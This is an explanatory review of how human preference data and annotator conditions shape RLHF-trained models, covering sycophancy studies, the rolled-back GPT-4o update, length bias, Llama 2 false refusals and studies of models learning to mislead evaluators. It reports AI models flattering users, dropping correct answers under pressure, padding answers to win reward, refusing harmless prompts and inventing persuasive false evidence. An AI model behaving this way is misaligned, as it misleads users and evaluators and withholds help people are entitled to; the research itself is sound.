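P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

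Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was one of the strongest features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful answers.

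A fixed list can't reveal preferences that nobody thought to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, therefore extract the features from the data:

1. They turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible features.
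3. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. The researchers discard descriptions that don't fit new pairs.
4. They estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant.

Some annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched a feature the method had found in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features absent from the pair.

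The results differ greatly between datasets. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. PRISM and Community Alignment contain judgments from people in several countries.

| Feature of an answer | Dataset | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | LMArena | −31 points |
| Uses headings, lists and bold type | LMArena | +19 |
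| Goes along with a violent or illegal request | Anthropic | −14 |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | Anthropic | −14 |
| Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | PRISM | −14 |
| Stays optimistic and leaves out criticism | Community Alignment | +12 |
| Is definitive and unqualified | Reddit | +8 |

These are correlations, and a reward model can learn lessons from them that raters never intended. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often. Three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and Movva and colleagues think sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise it where it is relevant. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, so their results don't show how raters weigh truth against style.

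### Sycophancy

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on arguments that users said they liked. When a user doubted a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To test whether human feedback was responsible for sycophancy, the researchers examined the reward model Anthropic had used for Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy, including praise for work the user liked, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two forms of sycophancy decreased. The reward model therefore did not remove sycophancy, but these tests don't show that it was the main source.

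They also asked crowdworkers to choose between a reply that corrected a misconception and one that persuasively agreed with it. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model preferred the agreeable reply 45% of the time. The researchers deliberately made the test difficult by picking each agreeable reply from 4,096 attempts and not letting the crowdworkers look anything up.

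Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, therefore had a language model judge the user's claim as well as the answer. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer and how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The last column gives the difference between these two rates for moral or interpersonal claims that the model considered invalid.

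| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. That conclusion is fair for Community Alignment, but Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured responses that agreed with bad moral claims.

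A weak preference can also have a large effect after training. Leaving out ties, raters in Anthropic's data preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.35. At its optimum, RLHF multiplies the relative probability of the agreeable answer by e^(0.35/β), which is about 35 if β is 0.1. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the model would then give the agreeable one 97% of the time. For Community Alignment, the same calculation gives 73%. These are upper-end figures because they assume that the answers differ only in agreeableness and that training reaches its optimum.

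Measurements on open models suggest that preference training usually adds much less. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. The three tests measure how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and how often it validates users or avoids challenging them.

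| Test | Model | Pre-trained | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
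| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Validates users | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after instruction tuning, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a later stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

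This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy, but weaker evidence about the role of human raters. Lambert notes that no open model comes with fully open human preference data, so the preference pairs for these three probably reflect AI judgments more than human ones. Human ratings could also have influenced the instruction-tuning stage indirectly, because other language models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had gone through preference training.

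Yang and colleagues measured how strongly different datasets activate a pattern inside the models that is linked to sycophancy. A set of human preferences taken from Reddit votes activated it less than the models' own instruction-tuning or preference data did. But Reddit users tend to favour critical answers, so their votes are a poor substitute for annotators' judgments. In the models' preference data, chosen answers activated the pattern more than rejected ones did, so the pairs pushed somewhat towards sycophancy.

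### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a commercial product is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, rather than from annotators following guidelines. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, and Project Lily's reviewers now look out for it, but users can press thumbs-up for any reason, including that the answer flattered them.

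OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering one two points ahead. If user ratings have a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer wins when

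2w > 1 − w

that is, when *w* exceeds one third. Below that weight, the new signal seems harmless in this comparison, and a small further increase reverses the result.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it. User approval had also been a training signal, so a test based on approval was unlikely to catch the sycophancy.

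Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block launches over problems with personality, deception or reliability even when user tests look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had promised to refine the company's training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

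This is stronger evidence than a test of a finished model because the behaviour followed a known change in the rewards. But the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and the rollback reversed all the changes at once. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report training a version without the user ratings. The case is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much they contributed here.

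### Long answers

Researchers have traced length more directly because they can measure it exactly and reward it on its own. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B models with RLHF on three datasets. Paid annotators labelled the pairs in WebGPT, upvotes on a technical forum ranked those in Stack, and a language model generated the better and worse answers in RLCD.

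| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens per answer before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens per answer after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

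For the fourth row, they grouped answers of similar length and compared scores within each group. On WebGPT, almost all the improvement in reward came from writing more. For the last row, they replaced the reward model with a formula that only measured how close an answer was to a target length, and the results were about as good. However, language models imitating human annotators judged these comparisons, and these models may favour long answers too.

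WebGPT's annotators preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model's confidence was low on most pairs and high mainly on those where the longer answer had won. Much of the length bias therefore came from how the reward model learned rather than from the strength of annotators' preference for longer answers.

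Another test balanced the preference data so that longer answers no longer won more often. On Stack, the resulting chat model wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and it won 57% of comparisons with the normally trained version. This directly links the preference data to the length of the model's answers, though the raters were forum users. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation between length and preference but left the reward model only 52.6% accurate, barely better than guessing.

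*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) later confirmed that the preference for length is small, with chosen answers only slightly longer on average, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies it. Correcting the bias can also cause errors. Some requests need long answers, and *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that methods for removing the bias more than doubled failures on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that several newer reward models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, sometimes favour a short wrong answer over a longer correct one.

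### Refusals of harmless requests

To study over-refusal while developing Llama 2, Meta trained versions of the model with increasing amounts of safety data and a fixed amount of helpfulness data. With more safety data, the model became more likely to refuse harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as one asking how to make a dessert called "sex in a pan". False refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on prompts Meta had chosen because they sounded dangerous.

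Because Meta deliberately varied the safety data, this is better evidence than the behaviour of a finished model would be. But it doesn't show that annotators wanted the model to refuse recipes. If most training prompts containing the word "sex" were unsafe, annotators could have judged every pair correctly and the model could still have learned to avoid the word. The remedy would then be to add harmless prompts with the same words.

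Guidelines can also cause over-refusal. A model trained on labels that followed Surge's ban on medical advice would refuse to give such advice because of the vendor's policy, regardless of what the annotators thought.

Human raters don't generally favour refusals. LMArena's voters strongly disliked them, while Anthropic's annotators preferred them for violent or illegal requests. *Preference learning in shades of gray* finds that refusal hardly distinguishes chosen from rejected answers in the preference data it analyses.

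An experiment by Movva and colleagues shows that a small number of judgments about refusals can have a large effect on a reward model. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which voters had typically chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal. The reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no measurable loss on other tests. The experiment concerned the opposite problem, a model that refuses too little, and it tested only the reward model, not a language model trained with it.

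### Wrong answers that persuade

Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers notice fewer errors in assertive answers, and Anthropic's annotators also gave lower ratings to answers that expressed uncertainty. A model that learns from such judgments could become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with people. In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers used three reward signals:

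- a reward model trained on human judgments of arguments about such passages
- a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes
- for programs, whether the code passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people check code

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and the students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Both groups earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The outputs' accuracy barely changed with training, but evaluators approved them more often. The last column counts wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

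| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as quotations with precise statistics. Generated programs became harder to read, and wrong ones more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

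The evaluators worked under severe time pressure. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. Even before RLHF, the evaluators were wrong on more than 40% of two-option questions, not much better than guessing. Evaluators with more time might be harder to mislead.

A more serious objection concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found what they describe as major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the three experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They did not rerun the other two, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, so the idea remains plausible. However, the numbers in the table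 are not reliable estimates of how much ordinary RLHF increases persuasive errors.

### Causes other than human raters

AI judges can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an AI judge reward agreement. They trained a small Llama model with grading rules that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values increased inappropriate agreement by 2.95 points. Values chosen at random sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it, so the result doesn't show that AI feedback usually causes sycophancy.

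Information supplied during a conversation had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user right before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, without any further training. OpenAI also used a new system prompt to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy before replacing the model. The same model can therefore behave differently for two people, and neither can infer from its behaviour what raters rewarded.

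Each possible cause requires a different comparison:

| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Pre-training or example answers | The same model before and after preference training |
| Human raters' preferences | Models trained on the same pairs, labelled under different guidelines |
| AI feedback | Models trained on the same pairs, labelled by people or by an AI judge |
| Errors in the reward model | Its scores against new human judgments of the same answers |
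| System prompt or user profile | The same model with and without it |

Outsiders can usually vary only the prompt and the profile of a commercial model. The other comparisons require earlier versions of the model, its reward model or its preference data, which companies rarely release. A company could run all of them. The cheapest would be to have annotators judge a sample of the chat model's highest-scoring answers again, with enough time and the means to check facts. If they rejected many of those answers, either the reward model is at fault or the original annotators missed errors that more careful annotators can catch.

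## What annotators report about how the work is done

Annotators can describe the conditions they worked under, which helps because a released model's behaviour can't show how carefully they read its training data. In surveys and interviews from 2025 and 2026, they complain of short timers, changing rules and tasks outside their expertise. Some admit to having a chatbot do the work, and one admits to picking bad answers on purpose. These accounts rarely come with the labels, so readers usually have to infer the effect on label quality.

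### A survey of US data workers

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Are the metrics for staying in good standing clear? | Completely clear 14%, somewhat unclear 50%, very unclear 36% |
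| How effective was your training? | Highly 15%, moderately 49%, not effective 36% |
| How often do you get tasks you aren't adequately trained for? | Several times a day 20%, several times a week 26%, at least once a month 37%, never 13% |

The survey found that 46% of respondents get tasks without adequate training several times a week or more, which is a high share. The headline figure, that 87% regularly get such tasks, counts everyone who didn't answer "never".

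Vendors set an estimated time per task for 69% of respondents, more than half of whom felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker described having five paid minutes to check a video that could last three hours. A former worker at Outlier, another platform, said that a task could expire after an hour, leaving the annotator unpaid for it.

Workers also blamed the instructions. An AI fact-checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described having to reach 97% accuracy with guidelines that didn't cover many of the answers they had to rate.

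The union and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. Many respondents also rated search results or moderated content, so the percentages don't describe preference annotators specifically.

WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, from a European academic project, describes 137 interviews with data workers and classifies about 8% of such workers as completely dependent on the work for their main income. In the US survey, 45% had no other job. The questions differed, but the European researchers found that poor conditions affect dependent workers most, so a sample with many of them will make conditions look worse. Workers in the European project similarly complained about unclear rules. Algorithms decided who got tasks and sometimes how much the tasks paid, often without workers knowing how.

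### Google's contracted raters

For a Guardian article in September 2025, Varsha Bansal interviewed 10 current and former employees of GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google's Gemini. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom Bansal quotes, reprinted the full text in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025).

One rater said that after six months her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. She had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Reading two such responses takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace, so the change would have cut the time left for checking and rating from 26 minutes to 11.

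Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who started with less than a week of training, said managers first told her to put quality before quantity. Two months later, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". One of her tasks was to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about.

In December 2024, Google told contractors to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. The rule may do little harm if Google uses those notes to exclude or reweight ratings. Otherwise, a rating of how clearly an answer explains chemotherapy could count as a rating of the whole answer.

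When raters disagreed, they met to settle the difference. One rater said "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli agreed that status and motivation can influence such meetings, but said working together can also improve accuracy.

Google responded that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, raters' mistakes distort Google's evaluations rather than its training data. Those mistakes could still affect the finished product if Google uses the evaluations to choose between versions of a model. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

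### Which errors these conditions would cause

Other first-hand accounts describe lower pay for review work and frequent project changes. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a mathematics platform that advertised $50 an hour but paid $25 for reviewing other people's prompts, which made up half the tasks. The lower rate gives reviewers less reason to be thorough. In an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), a screenwriter recounts joining and losing seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Someone who changes projects this often has to learn new guidelines every few weeks. Mercor, a vendor, told the writer that it tries to give as much notice of changes as possible.

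| Condition | Likely error | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time to check facts | Shared bias towards fluent, confident answers, plus random slips | Gold items in which the more polished answer is wrong |
| Tasks outside the annotator's expertise | The same bias, concentrated in specialist subjects | Second review by an expert |
| Rules that change often | Opposite labels on similar pairs, each correct under one version | A record of which guidelines applied to each label |
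| Unclear performance metrics | Choices based on guesses about what reviewers reward | Written reasons, compared with the guidelines |
| Pressure in consensus meetings | One person's mistake recorded as agreement | Keeping the votes from before the meeting |
| Low pay for reviewing | Approval of faulty work | Known errors planted in the work under review |
| Frequent changes of project | Beginners' mistakes | Gold items in each annotator's first days |

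Time pressure is especially worrying because annotators in a hurry may all rely on the same shortcuts, and collecting more votes doesn't correct a bias they share.

Some unusual labels reflect an annotator's perspective rather than poor conditions. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, used interviews to study people who collect and label images. They found that clients expect quick, objective work, but workers bring their own perspectives to categories such as gender or race. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, criticise projects for treating annotators as interchangeable. They asked 30 crowdworkers to reflect on how their social position shaped their judgments in a language-model alignment task. Written reasons can help separate a considered minority view from a rushed choice, but annotators need time to write them.

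### Annotators who use AI

Annotators under time pressure can also ask a chatbot for help. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who work on OpenAI's models. One document describes projects with more than ten thousand contractors.

Contractors may not use AI for this work, and reviewers may not use it either, even for grammar or translation. The document tells reviewers not to use AI detectors such as GPTZero, which it calls unreliable. Reviewers should instead judge the overall pattern, not a single clue such as repetitive words, certain punctuation or unusually fast work. They may not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

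Two of the three contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

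No public figures show how common AI use is among preference annotators, but researchers have measured it on crowdwork sites. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. After GPTZero caught only six of ten summaries that the researchers had written with ChatGPT, they trained their own detector for this task and checked its results against logged keystrokes. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), tested ways to discourage AI use.

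Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They counted respondents as suspected AI users if they admitted using AI or had a suspicious pattern of copying and pasting.

| Study | Work done | Date | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 46 summaries on Mechanical Turk | June 2023 | 33–46% |
| *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* | Summaries | 2023 | About 30% |
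| Xu and Malkin, Prolific | 5-minute survey, 50 people | July–August 2025 | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin, Mechanical Turk | 5-minute survey, 49 people | July–August 2025 | 83.7% |

The 8% on Prolific is four people, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or that one person controlled several accounts. The gap between the sites is too large to be chance, but neither rate can be used to estimate the rate in a vendor's workforce.

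These studies also looked at writing tasks, while preference annotation often requires only a click. Xu and Malkin mainly checked for people who copied text out of the survey and pasted other text in. An annotator who asks a chatbot which answer is better can take a screenshot and then click, leaving no pasted text for the software to detect.

Fast completion is also a poor clue that someone used AI. Suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds on the survey, compared with 372 for everyone else, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

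Requiring a written reason gives reviewers something to inspect, and experienced reviewers may be good at spotting AI text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) finds that frequent ChatGPT users detect it accurately. But they judged whole articles and had a week for each batch of 60, while a reviewer of preference data may see only two sentences. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers reported seeing AI-written ones. Their most common clue was an AI-like writing style, which is a subjective judgment.

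Even a fairly accurate reviewer will flag many honest people if most annotators don't use AI. For example, if 80 of 1,000 annotators use AI, a reviewer who catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 64 AI users and 46 honest annotators. Keeping the reasons for a flag secret makes cheating harder, but it also makes it harder for those 46 people to defend themselves.

Widespread AI use by annotators would mainly cause shared bias. If two of three annotators follow the same model's advice, that model's answer wins every majority vote. Agreement would rise, which could make the data look better. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users' answers were more alike than other people's. Developers can catch the model's mistakes by including gold items that popular chatbots get wrong, but they can't use gold items to identify someone who copies a correct answer.

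When workers use AI, their labels aren't necessarily worse. In the 2023 follow-up, AI use produced high-quality but uniform summaries. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut its use by about half. But workers asked not to use it included fewer of the key terms in their summaries. Even if an AI label is good, the developer has paid for human judgment and received something it could have produced for less than a cent. It may then use that label to check whether another AI judge agrees with people.

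*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Nvidia's successor to HelpSteer2, reports that its vendors took several measures to keep annotators from using language models. Blocking copy and paste alone may not be enough. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. On Prolific, suspected AI use fell from four people in 50 to none when participants were asked not to use it, though a difference that small could be chance.

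### Random and deliberately bad choices

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox they chose outputs at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They wanted to sabotage the training but weren't sure it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

That doubt is reasonable if the work is evenly spread. If one of 300 annotators always picks the worse answer, the flip rate rises by about 0.3 percentage points, and the developer needs roughly 1% more labels to compensate. But a few people often do much of the work. WebGPT's five busiest contractors each did about a tenth of it. If one of them had always picked the worse answer and everyone else had been right, OpenAI would have needed about 1.6 times as many labels, or 1.2 times as many if that person had chosen at random.

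Repeated pairs expose someone who chooses at random, because they will contradict themselves on about half of them. Someone who always picks the worst answer will repeat their choices reliably and could even earn a bonus for consistency. Gold items catch both, as long as they look like ordinary tasks, because a saboteur who recognises a test can answer it correctly and go back to picking bad answers.

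Projects can also look for careless work in written explanations. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, annotators had to explain every judgment. A language model scored how specific each explanation was, and staff manually reviewed annotators with many poor ones. If staff confirmed the problem, they removed all of that annotator's work, and they also removed clearly rushed cases. This should catch vague explanations such as "A is better", but an annotator who chooses at random can easily have a chatbot write a specific reason.

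### Would higher pay or more expertise help?

AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that AI systems will be better and safer if companies treat data workers as skilled workers. This is plausible, because better-paid workers can spend longer on a difficult task and have more to lose by cheating. But the survey measured working conditions, not the accuracy of labels.

The crowdwork studies show that pay isn't the only factor in suspected AI use. Xu and Malkin paid $15 an hour on both sites, the same rate Veselovsky and colleagues had paid in 2023, but suspected AI use still differed greatly between the sites. Screening, site rules and the kind of people who use each site may matter more than a modest raise.

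The way a vendor pays annotators can matter as much as the rate. Suppose a vendor pays $14 an hour but counts only five minutes per task. An annotator who takes ten minutes to check the facts earns $7 an hour. Raising the rate to $20 lifts this to $10, but an annotator who finishes in five minutes still earns twice as much per hour. If annotators are paid for all the time they work, as OpenAI did for WebGPT, they no longer earn less per hour for being careful. The developer then needs other checks to make sure they spend the extra time on the work.

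The study of AI-text detectors supports hiring people with relevant experience. All five annotators in its first experiment had university degrees, but skill at detecting AI text came from frequently using ChatGPT for writing. A degree in an unrelated subject may not help much. This matters in mathematics, medicine and law, where a developer can't expect most annotators to recognise a subtle error.

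Workers also report that some projects waste expertise. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had recruited biology experts but, apart from one task, had given them the same work as everyone else. A business specialist at Outlier said a reviewer without that background had marked their answer down, and that managers preferred more output to a proper appeal. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes specialists who earn $150 an hour or more but remain easy to replace.

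### Linking the accounts to the labels

Annotators at different vendors make similar complaints, so short timers and poor training are probably real problems, but the complaints don't show how common these problems are. Bansal interviewed ten people from a workforce of roughly 1,500 to 2,000. The documents Cox obtained support the contractors' account of the rules, but the claim that many people have broken them rests on anonymous sources. Nondisclosure agreements also discourage annotators from discussing their work in detail.

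There is even less evidence that working conditions changed the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit the effects of annotators' mental state. It finds extensive evidence of psychological strain among content moderators but little direct evidence from preference ranking, and it doesn't claim that such strain affected any particular model's training data.

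Vendors could test some of these effects with records they may already have. When a time limit drops from 30 minutes to 15, a vendor could compare the same annotators' accuracy on hidden gold items before and after the change. Annotators whose limit stayed the same would be the comparison group. If accuracy fell only in the first group, and mostly on items where the wrong answer was more polished, the shorter limit would be the likely cause.
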